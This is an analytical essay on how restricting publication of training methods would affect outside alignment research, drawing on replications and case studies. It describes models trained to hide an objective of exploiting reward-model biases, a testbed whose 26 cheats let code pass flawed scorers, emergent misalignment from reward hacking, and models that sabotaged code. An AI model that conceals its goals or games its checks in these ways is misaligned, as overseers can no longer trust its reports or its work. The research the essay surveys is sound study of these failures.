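Training an open and a closed model in both kinds of environment would be the best way to find out whether the model or the environment matters more.

| | Open environments | Production environments |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | Results from almost none to strong | None published |
| Closed models | None published | Strong misalignment in Anthropic's paper |

All four combinations would need the same hints or documents, the same penalty, the same tests and the same grader. If Claude became broadly misaligned in UK AISI's environment but Olmo did not, the difference between the models would probably be the cause. If Olmo became misaligned only in Anthropic's environments, something about those environments would be the cause. Misalignment could also require a particular model in a particular environment, in which case one combination would show a large effect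 and the other three would show little.

Each cell would need several runs. The two Olmo 7B document runs suggest a standard deviation of about 2 points for the aggregate score and 18 for the colleague test. By the formula given earlier for comparing training runs, about three runs per cell would detect a 5-point difference in the aggregate, and about 14 would detect a 20-point difference on the colleague test. Detecting a difference of the same size between the environment's effects on the two models would take about twice as many runs. Two runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, so a careful team would start with a few more and then recalculate.

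Anthropic could fill both empty cells without publishing its environments or weights. UK AISI's environments are public, so Anthropic could train a Claude model in them. It could also download Olmo 3, train that model in Anthropic's production environments and release only the scores. These experiments would take computing and staff time, and outsiders would have to trust the company's account of what it did. Letting an outside team supervise the runs would reduce that problem.

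The experiment would not identify which feature of a model matters, because Claude and Olmo differ in size, pretraining data and the training that gives each its character. Golechha and colleagues suspect that open models have a weaker sense of who they are and so are less likely to conclude from their bad actions that they are bad models. Researchers could test this on Olmo alone by adding character training before RL. The experiment should also include Llama, since the choice of open model seems to make a large difference.

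Some of the other questions can be answered without Anthropic's help. Anyone could train Olmo in Jose and Stastny's environment, or train Llama there without hints to see if it still becomes misaligned. Trying Yudelson and Ivanov's environments with synthetic documents would be harder, because they released their trained models but share the full environment code only on request. They thought it would be irresponsible to publish environments designed to encourage misbehaviour, since a company might add them to its training data without checking. This caution is reasonable, and sharing the code on request limits the loss to other researchers.

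### What the open replications achieved

Supporters of restriction can instead point out that other teams were able to test the claim even though Anthropic withheld its weights, its environments and much of its recipe. UK AISI published its replication about four months after the original paper, with three authors compared with the original's 21. Claude ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the code, and the team did most of the training on a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. Jose and Stastny's RL run was smaller than UK AISI's.

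The replications also taught researchers things that an exact copy of Anthropic's experiment might not have. UK AISI discovered the effect of the KL penalty because it had to choose its own settings and read the transcripts. Jose and Stastny later drew on both Anthropic's and UK AISI's versions of two misalignment tests when they made their own.

So a developer can withhold a lot without making its claim untestable, if it describes the experiment clearly and publishes the tests. The replicators got the rest from other people: public programming problems, published algorithms, a free training library and, for UK AISI, the Olmo checkpoints. One company's secrecy did relatively little damage because so much else was open. A general ban on publishing training methods would restrict some of those materials.

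Even with all that material, outsiders still can't explain why Claude became so consistently misaligned or how well Anthropic's remedy works in the models the company sells. Golechha and colleagues list the missing details of Anthropic's pipeline among their main limitations. They can rule out possible causes one at a time in open models, but they can't check any explanation against the original.

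## Which alignment research depends on open recipes

UK AISI needed openly published materials from several stages of training to test Anthropic's claim about reward hacking. Many alignment studies need much less. How much a ban on publishing methods would harm alignment research depends on the minimum access each kind of study needs.

### Five levels of access

Some research requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Outside evaluators needed only this access to find the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a more formal example, a 2025 test by Götting and colleagues that measures knowledge relevant to biological weapons with hard multiple-choice questions, some with images. Without query access, outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account of what a model knows.

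Other research needs the weights. Che and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making models resist tampering. To test them, they fine-tuned the models and disturbed their internal activity partway through a calculation, which nobody can do through an ordinary chat service. Independent attacks matter because defences tend to do worse when someone other than the inventor tests them. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence tested by a second team withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A few experiments need more than queries but not the weights themselves, because some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, as OpenAI does with GPT-4o.

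A third group of studies needs a post-training recipe. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective so that other researchers could test whether their methods would find it. Nobody knows what hidden objectives, if any, a downloaded model has, so the team had to plant a known one, which required a training method.

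Research on how models learn to cheat needs environments where cheating can be detected. EleutherAI built coding tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, and a sound scorer that shows whether a model with a high score solved the task. With ordinary coding problems, it could have measured only how many a model passed.

The most demanding studies need pretraining data, and often checkpoints too. To learn what happens when a model never reads about dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues had to train models from scratch on two versions of the same data, which is impossible with only finished weights.

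### The open base in late 2026

Ai2's current recipes go back to Tülu 3, a post-training project it released in autumn 2024. Nathan Lambert, who organised the project, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the goal was to post-train Meta's Llama 3 base model better than Meta had. The Tülu 3 paper coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used the same general approach for R1 a few months later.

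Ai2 extended this to the whole training process with Olmo 3. It published a separate dataset for each post-training stage, the training logs, and the tool it used to remove test questions from its data. It also published the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text from which it selected its pretraining mix, and smaller samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for groups with less computing power. The European Open Source AI Index, an outside listing, links to the data, weights and code and describes them as well organised.

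Olmo 3 RL-Zero, one part of the release, is directly relevant to the dispute over random rewards. It applies reinforcement learning straight to the 7-billion-parameter base model in maths, coding, instruction following and a general mix. Ettinger and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data, so if random rewards improve the model's scores, researchers can largely rule out memorised test questions as the cause.

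At Ettinger and colleagues' price of $2 per GPU-hour, trying four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning cost about $74,000, and extending reinforcement learning by 21 days cost about $226,000. Most university groups could not pay for either, but they can start from a published checkpoint and train only the stage they want to study, as UK AISI did.

Companies supply much of the rest. DeepSeek published GRPO, and ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO with its code and the problem set used for training. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba released the weights that most of the studies in this section start from, and the start-up Goodfire released tools for examining the inside of a Llama model. Any of these companies could stop publishing for commercial reasons.

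Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in early 2026, and Lambert has also left. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" for a nonprofit. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Microsoft hired Farhadi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo work. The article also reports that Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, prefers applied AI to open foundation models and is replacing annual funding with funding for individual proposals.

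Ai2 has other funding. According to Jon Peddie Research, the US National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, in cash and equipment, to a five-year project on open models for science. The project's computing cluster is now running.

Ai2 was also still publishing in December 2026. In October it had released Olmo-core 3, a library for training large models that use only part of their network for each token. On November 30 it began a week of fully open releases, including the web-research agent DR Tulu 2 with its code, data and technical report. But six of the nine items on its news page for August to November were about applications such as climate, satellite images, cancer research and robotics, which fits the funder's preferences.

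Olmo has few fully open substitutes other than Stanford's Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of finished assistants, K2-V2 was the only one from another organisation to come close to Olmo on competition maths, scoring 78.4 on the 2024 AIME against Olmo's 80.6. Even without a publication ban, alignment researchers would depend on one or two other groups for an up-to-date recipe if Ai2 stopped training general models.

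### Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining

Developers usually try to make models safe after pretraining, for example by training them to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can undo this with a little fine-tuning, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the protection would last longer if the model never learned that knowledge.

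Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a Llama model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on biology with possible military uses. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without going to the second stage. The second stage was a small language model that read the remaining documents and judged whether they were about dangerous topics or only ordinary biology. It used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

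The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. It trained one on unfiltered data. For another, it removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining documents. For a third, it used the second stage to recover harmless documents for the last part of training. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training data does not explain the filtered models' gaps in knowledge.

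The standard test was a poor measure of ignorance because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent loss.

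In the main experiment, the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly failed even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

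That is a strong result compared with earlier defences, but a modest barrier in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at Ai2's hourly price, and an attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, say it is unclear whether getting such text would be a real obstacle.

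Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences work better together. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination the team tried.

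O'Brien and colleagues could run the experiment because they had a public collection of web text, a published model design from 2023 and chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. At the training speed Ai2 reports for a model of similar size, each model would take about 20,000 GPU-hours to train and cost about $40,000. The team released its models and code.

### A model with a hidden objective

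Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had run an "auditing game", in which four human teams investigated a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Such a model is called a model organism, meaning one that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. This one tried to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their biases, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B and released their version.

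The researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and to answers that end by recommending a film. This training taught Llama about the biases but did little to make it act on them.

The next stage trained the model to exploit the biases. For each prompt, the team collected six answers, four of them generated with instructions to do so. One classifier listed the biases that could have applied to each answer, and another listed those the answer had used. Each answer's reward was the number of biases that appeared on both lists. Preference tuning then pushed the model towards the two highest-scoring answers and away from the two lowest. In the last stage, Claude wrote conversations designed to extract a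 confession, and the team trained the model to prefer answers that concealed its objective.

The finished model exploited biases that the team had left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviors. It almost never admitted its secret under automated questioning, even when the questioner had already been given the secret.

Anthropic's team got the original model to reveal information about the biases in two ways. Asking it to continue a conversation as the user worked in 1.2 per cent of samples, and asking it to complete a third-person description of itself worked in 11.4 per cent. Neither method worked on the Llama version after its final stage of training.

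Sheshadri and colleagues had more success examining the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that each respond to certain kinds of content. One of the 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the synthetic documents. The autoencoder had never been trained on this model or its documents, so an auditor might be able to use one off the shelf. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the team was unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the answer.

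Anthropic had used reinforcement learning in the second stage, but Sheshadri and colleagues avoided it in their replication because of the "complex infrastructure with limited open-source support". They published on Anthropic's alignment blog, and people from the original project took part. If even they thought the open tools for reinforcement learning were too much trouble in December 2025, a small outside group would have found them at least as hard to use.

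The substitution may have affected the result. When the team tried supervised fine-tuning instead of preference tuning, the model became less likely to exploit biases it had not practised exploiting. The researchers suspect that some training examples showed the model passing up a chance to exploit a bias, and that supervised fine-tuning taught it to do the same. Finding out how reinforcement learning would have compared would require running it.

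### EleutherAI's testbed for reward hacking

EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, has about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to cheat. Some of the cheats are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code. Others are hard to spot, such as one where the scorer works out the correct answers from the same inputs it passes to the model's program, so the program can change the inputs to ones whose answers it already knows. The problem descriptions contain clues to the flaws, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

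The testbed has a flawed scorer for each kind of cheating, plus a secure scorer. The difference between the flawed and secure scores estimates how much the model is cheating. This estimate is imperfect because a flawed scorer can also pass an honest program with a bug, which accounted for many of the apparent hacks in early versions.

EleutherAI wanted to use djinn to test whether removing the easy opportunities to cheat would stop models from learning to exploit the difficult ones, and whether a few easily hacked test problems could give early warning during training. It first needed a model that learned to cheat, but could not produce one. It trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters under many settings, but they picked up hacking very slowly unless the prompt asked for it. Llama models were worse at finding the flaws, and the researchers had trouble setting up a training library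 that worked for both Qwen and Google's Gemma models.

EleutherAI then turned to supervised fine-tuning. It trained Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on the other 13 kinds. Both models found about 35 per cent of the flaws when asked to look for them. When not asked, gpt-oss still cheated about 25 per cent of the time and Qwen less than 5 per cent. EleutherAI continued with gpt-oss.

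This work has not tested the safeguards, so its main value so far is the testbed and a warning about the choice of model. The warning would have saved time for anyone planning a similar experiment on Qwen, which is a good reason to publish a failed training run.

### Do results from small open models carry over?

Supporters of restriction might reply that the loss is small. Frontier models are far larger than these open models and have had much more reinforcement learning, so an alignment method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model may be useless on a frontier model. Researchers have tried some results on a second model, with mixed success.

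| Result | First found in | Tried in | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering keeps knowledge out | Models of up to 500 million parameters | O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models | Yes |
| Filtering keeps knowledge out | Small research models | gpt-oss | No, for the filter OpenAI used |
| Training can plant a concealed objective | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes |
| Odd ways of questioning expose the objective | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B | No |
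| Synthetic documents can plant false beliefs | Anthropic's experiments | O'Brien and colleagues' models | No |
| Fine-tuning on hacks leads to new hacks unprompted | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen 3 32B | Barely |

The successes mostly show that something can be done, while the failures more often concern how well a particular technique works, which depends on details. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, tried to replace true facts about dangerous biology with false ones and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. They suspect their documents were too disjointed to give the model a coherent false belief, so the problem may have been the documents rather than the model's size.

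Model size explains little of the pattern in the table. Qwen 3 32B is larger than gpt-oss-20b but took up cheating much less readily. The differences between open model families are a problem when a method is tested on only one of them. Researchers can test several instead, but that requires more open models.

The objection is most convincing for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the standard biology test, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might pick up much more from the few dangerous documents that slip past a filter. It might also infer missing facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both as open questions. A frontier model with a search tool can also look up what it was never taught, and O'Brien and colleagues' open-book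 test suggests that this would defeat filtering used alone.

None of the comparisons in the table is between a small open model and a current frontier model. Outsiders can't run that comparison because they can't retrain a frontier model, and developers who try open results on their own systems rarely report what happened. The nearest thing to evidence is Anthropic's statement that methods from its auditing game informed later audits of production models, but the game used a Claude model rather than an open one.

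The capability gap between open and closed models is also smaller for weights than for recipes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, while Lambert wrote in 2026 that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further back. Researchers can therefore use small open models to find out which faults are possible and to discard methods that fail even there. Success on these models is weak evidence that a method will work at the frontier, so developers would have to test that themselves.

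### What a ban would stop

The effect of a ban depends on whether it covers only new methods or also recipes already published. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect on researchers outside the frontier developers.

| Access the research needs | Ban on new methods only | Ban that also covers existing recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Weights | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected |
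| Post-training recipe | Slowed | Mostly stopped |
| Environments | Slowed | Mostly stopped |
| Pretraining data and checkpoints | Slowed, then largely stopped | Stopped |

Research that needs only queries or weights would continue, since a developer can release a model without saying how it was trained. This is a large part of alignment research, including most testing of finished models and most work on their internal workings. Some of it would still suffer indirectly. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues used only weights and a public tool to search inside a model for a hidden objective, but they knew what to look for because someone had planted the objective with a published method.

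Post-training studies could continue for some time with existing methods, and they are usually small enough to stay below the draft treaty's computing limits. Training environments are more likely to be restricted, because a set of coding problems that teaches a model to cheat can also teach it to code, and a cautious reviewer might block both uses.

Pretraining experiments would be affected most. By the usual rule of thumb, training each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's lowest threshold. The team would have needed permission for every run, even though Article VIII probably would not restrict the research itself.

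A government could try to limit the damage by letting anyone keep using and sharing today's recipes while banning the publication of better ones. *Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that this might work, because it reported a new result in 2025 using a model design published two years earlier, and it did not need its models to be competitive. Researchers could use Olmo 3 for years to study how training data shapes a model's knowledge.

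A freeze would work less well for faults that come from new kinds of training. Lambert mentions that the leading developers are progressing rapidly in training agents and in on-policy distillation, where a stronger model corrects a weaker one's own attempts. If either causes a new fault, outsiders with 2025 recipes could not reproduce it. The difficulties that Sheshadri and colleagues and EleutherAI had with reinforcement learning would also remain, because fixing the open tools often means publishing better training methods.

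Frozen recipes would still need upkeep. Someone has to correct errors in the data and adapt the code to new chips, and Ai2 has already lost several of the people who know Olmo best. A freeze would preserve much more of the research if it allowed repairs and new methods that mainly affect safety. Officials would have to decide which methods qualify, and one that makes reinforcement learning more reliable would be hard to classify.

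## Concentration of alignment expertise inside frontier developers

If outsiders had to keep using today's training methods, people inside frontier developers would soon know far more than anyone else about how new models acquire their faults. Alignment expertise can become concentrated because most alignment researchers work at a few companies, because those companies choose the questions that everyone studies, or because only their employees can judge the answers. Each can happen without the others. For example, a field could have thousands of university researchers, none of whom knows enough about current training to tell whether a company's result is right.

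### What happens when outsiders can't see current training

Outside researchers would first lose the ability to experiment on current training methods. They could still test a finished agent, but they couldn't change one stage of its training to see whether a fault disappears. Teaching would suffer next, because students learn reinforcement learning largely by running and modifying published code, and professors can't teach methods they have never seen. Students who wanted to learn current methods would have to get a job at a developer.

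Employees would also gain influence over what everyone else studies, because they see new faults first and outsiders can follow up only on those a company reports. This has already happened with reward hacking, which three outside teams studied after Anthropic reported its result. The question was worth studying, but no outsider could have discovered the effect in Anthropic's production environments.

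Judging alignment research takes much the same knowledge as doing it. UK AISI, for instance, could not tell whether its finding about KL penalties applies to commercial models. If secrecy lasted long enough, only a company's own staff and its competitors' staff would be qualified to review its alignment methods.

### Who writes alignment papers

Nobody has a reliable head count of alignment researchers, so counts of papers are the best guide to where they work. The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. It found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

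Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Together they account for at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the total. Company researchers also join papers more often than they lead them. DeepMind researchers led 42, fewer than MATS, a training programme for safety researchers (48), or the institute Mila (46). Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a detectable link to any of the safety organisations, companies or funders on the project's list.

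Counting conference papers understates companies' alignment work, since a lot of it appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts. The count includes just five papers on model organisms, for example, although Anthropic's auditing game and the attempts to rebuild it were all about a model organism. The project also estimates that it missed about 10 per cent of affiliations.

Other counts also show that the work is widely spread. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a research tracker at Georgetown University, lists 93 articles from Stanford between 2019 and 2024, 87 from Berkeley, and 86 each from MIT and Microsoft. *What holds AI safety together* counts 1,815 authors at 363 institutions across 200 prominent safety papers. Judging by published work, most alignment researchers are still outside the frontier developers.

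### Pay, computing power and secrecy

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publication records to US employment data for 42,000 researchers. The study does not separate out alignment researchers, who may have moved into industry at a different rate.

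Pay is an obvious reason for this concentration. Between 2001 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation, earnings for the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Companies also seem to attract the most promising people early. Schneier's *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* cites a 2025 model in which highly cited academics about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

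Secrecy can't have caused most of this movement into companies, because researchers moved while companies were still publishing their main methods. Akcigit and colleagues date the acceleration to around 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer. Publishing all training methods now would not close the pay gap between companies and universities or give universities more GPUs.

When researchers move from academia to companies, the public learns less. After leaving academia for good, researchers wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 per cent more patents. The drop in papers may come partly from company rules on publishing and partly from doing a different kind of job, but the data can't separate the two.

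Secrecy has more effect on who can judge the results. More money would not have given UK AISI the details it needed to replicate Anthropic's experiment exactly. A university that had the details but few chips could still check them for errors and test parts of the method on small models.

A ban on publication could also change whom companies hire. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology firms more strongly than moves to academic jobs. A student at a little-known university can demonstrate their ability to employers by publishing a good training method. If students couldn't do this, companies would probably rely more on personal contacts and their own fellowships.

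### What companies study and what they publish

Companies and universities study different problems. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,178 papers on AI risk and reliability from five companies and six US universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on pre-release alignment and testing. If companies came to dominate the field, problems that appear only once people use a model might get less attention. The comparison doesn't establish that universities follow the companies' lead, though. Funding for outside researchers is also concentrated. In the conference count, 120 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, while 10 acknowledged the next philanthropic funder.

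Two studies suggest that companies have retreated from academic publishing in general. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry funded less than 2 per cent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 per cent in 2020, and its share has since fallen by about 14 per cent. Companies may be publishing on their own websites instead. Both measures are shares of a fast-growing total, so companies could have published more papers while their share fell. The three conferences in the safety count accepted 3,669 papers in 2020 and 8,905 in 2024.

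The papers companies do publish have become better documented, and since 2018 they have tended to give more detail on code, data and hardware than purely academic papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests this may be because companies now mostly publish work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, readers learn little about the methods companies hold back, even from well-documented papers.

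In May 2025 CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, who described a shift from research to products at Meta, Google and OpenAI. Former Meta employees said the company's product group had taken computing power and staff from its research lab. Meta replied that its commitment to the lab "remains strong". Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers by six months.

The evidence on unpublished safety research is anecdotal. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work had not been published. A former OpenAI policy researcher, speaking anonymously, described a growing number of approvals and said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. But another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers gave similar accounts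 of their company, one of them in late 2023.

These accounts come from a handful of people and can't establish how much research companies withhold, or why. Much of it may be unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and many internal results are too minor to justify the time. Companies also have reasons to hold back important results, since a safety method can be a selling point and evidence of a model's bad behaviour attracts bad press. Some methods for supervising models also make them more capable, so publishing those methods would help rivals.

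### A test case: automated alignment research

If AI agents could do alignment research cheaply, outsiders might not need to hire scarce experts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic released in August. Chen was on Anthropic's fellowship programme, Wen is at Berkeley and Kirchner works at Anthropic.

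The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, the team chose an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one chip and sharing their results. They had to describe each method in writing before training and could not copy answers from Claude or any larger model.

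A separate program scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The program then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so closing 90, 60 and 40 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks would give 60 per cent. A method that failed to improve on any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall, even if it improved on all the others.

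The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and cost $150 an hour, compared with about $4 for an agent. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, but these did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

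Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capabilities. Researchers might have fixed some of these failures if they had been able to run the code once. The participants may also not represent the field's strongest researchers.

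Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and the humans look larger than it was. It reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages the ideas of six people. When the summary compares the best method from each group, the agents' method did 20 per cent better.

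All ten methods also lowered scores on a test of instruction following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check did not flag these declines because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix says the check rules out only a collapse. Readers can see the discrepancy because the appendix gives the scores.

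The benchmarks also only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. The results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on a single test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in the data a model reads), its method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. The same method widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one related test and closed 2.0 per cent of it on another.

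### What an outside group could repeat

| Part of the study | Could outsiders repeat it? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Search on small open models | Yes | The public code, a strong model to run the agents, and a few chips |
| Comparison with human ideas | Yes | New participants, at up to $36,000 for 30 ideas |
| Search on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters | Yes | More chips and a week per model |
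| Search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | No | A checkpoint that only Anthropic has |

The main experiment is cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 per failure, and the chips would probably add a few hundred dollars. Outsiders who wanted to use the same agents would still depend on a closed model. Anthropic could withdraw that model or limit what it helps with, as the company did for frontier model development in June 2026. Outsiders could use an open-weight model instead, but might get weaker results.

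They can't repeat the part most relevant to commercial systems. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples.

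Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Nobody outside the company can check that figure, because the procedure is secret. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, and the agent was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. An outside group could try something similar with Olmo 3, starting from a checkpoint that Ai2 saved before preference tuning and comparing the result with the finished model. That would test the general claim, but it wouldn't show whether the claim holds for Claude.

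The automated research agents relied heavily on open research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95 per cent used preference tuning. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4 per cent with it, although each setup was run only once. A ban on publishing would therefore deprive both human and automated researchers of new material, although agents inside a company could read its internal reports instead.

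Cheap agents would also make good tests more valuable, since people would still have to choose what the agents should improve. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in frontier models. Developers are likely to see these failures first, so outsiders with excellent agents could still be limited to problems that developers had already described.

### The case for leaving alignment to insiders

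Some concentration is useful because insiders work on the systems that matter most. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, and finding those reliably would take many long runs. Few outsiders could afford that, even with the complete training method. This is a good reason for developers to have strong alignment teams, but it doesn't justify doing without outside checks, because those teams' employers have a stake in the results.

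Companies also publish a lot of alignment work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud, along with a method for confining dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that can be switched off. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) came with code for an agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures. Outsiders can learn a great deal from such releases, as UK AISI did from Anthropic's prompts and tests. But companies choose what to release, and they rarely include production training methods. A broad legal ban could also stop a company from releasing something like A3, which is itself a training method.

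Developers can share sensitive results privately instead of publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Private sharing makes sense for an urgent flaw that only developers can fix, or for a safety method that would also help someone build a more capable model. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much members share or whether anyone enforces it. It also doesn't help students, universities or developers outside the forum. One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally anyway, but informal sharing is most likely to help companies whose staff live near each other.

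Supporters of restriction could also welcome having fewer experts, since fewer people could then pass on dangerous methods. This argument is most convincing for practical know-how that takes months to acquire, such as how to keep a very large training run stable, and weaker for a simple idea like GRPO. Concentrating experts in a few companies also makes them easier for a rich rival to find and hire.

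## Checking developers' safety claims when training is undisclosed

When most people who understand current training work for the companies that do it, everyone else has to decide how far to trust those companies' accounts of their models. How much outsiders can check depends on whether a claim is about the model's behaviour, the cause of that behaviour, or the training process. For example, a developer might claim that its model refuses to help make weapons (behaviour), that a particular kind of training made the model refuse (cause), or that the company removed certain data during training (process).

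| Claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Who can get the evidence today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "The model refuses" | Varied tests, including determined attempts to get round the refusal | Anyone who can query a released model; for an unreleased one, the developer and people it invites |
| Cause | "This training made it refuse" | Several training runs with the step and several without it | The developer; outsiders only for fully open models |
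| Process: scoring | "Graders never saw the chain of thought" | The scoring code, a record of what the graders received, and proof that both belong to this model | The developer, and assessors whose terms cover those records |
| Process: data | "This data was removed" | The final training data, and proof that the developer used nothing else | The developer; for Olmo 3, anyone can inspect the data |

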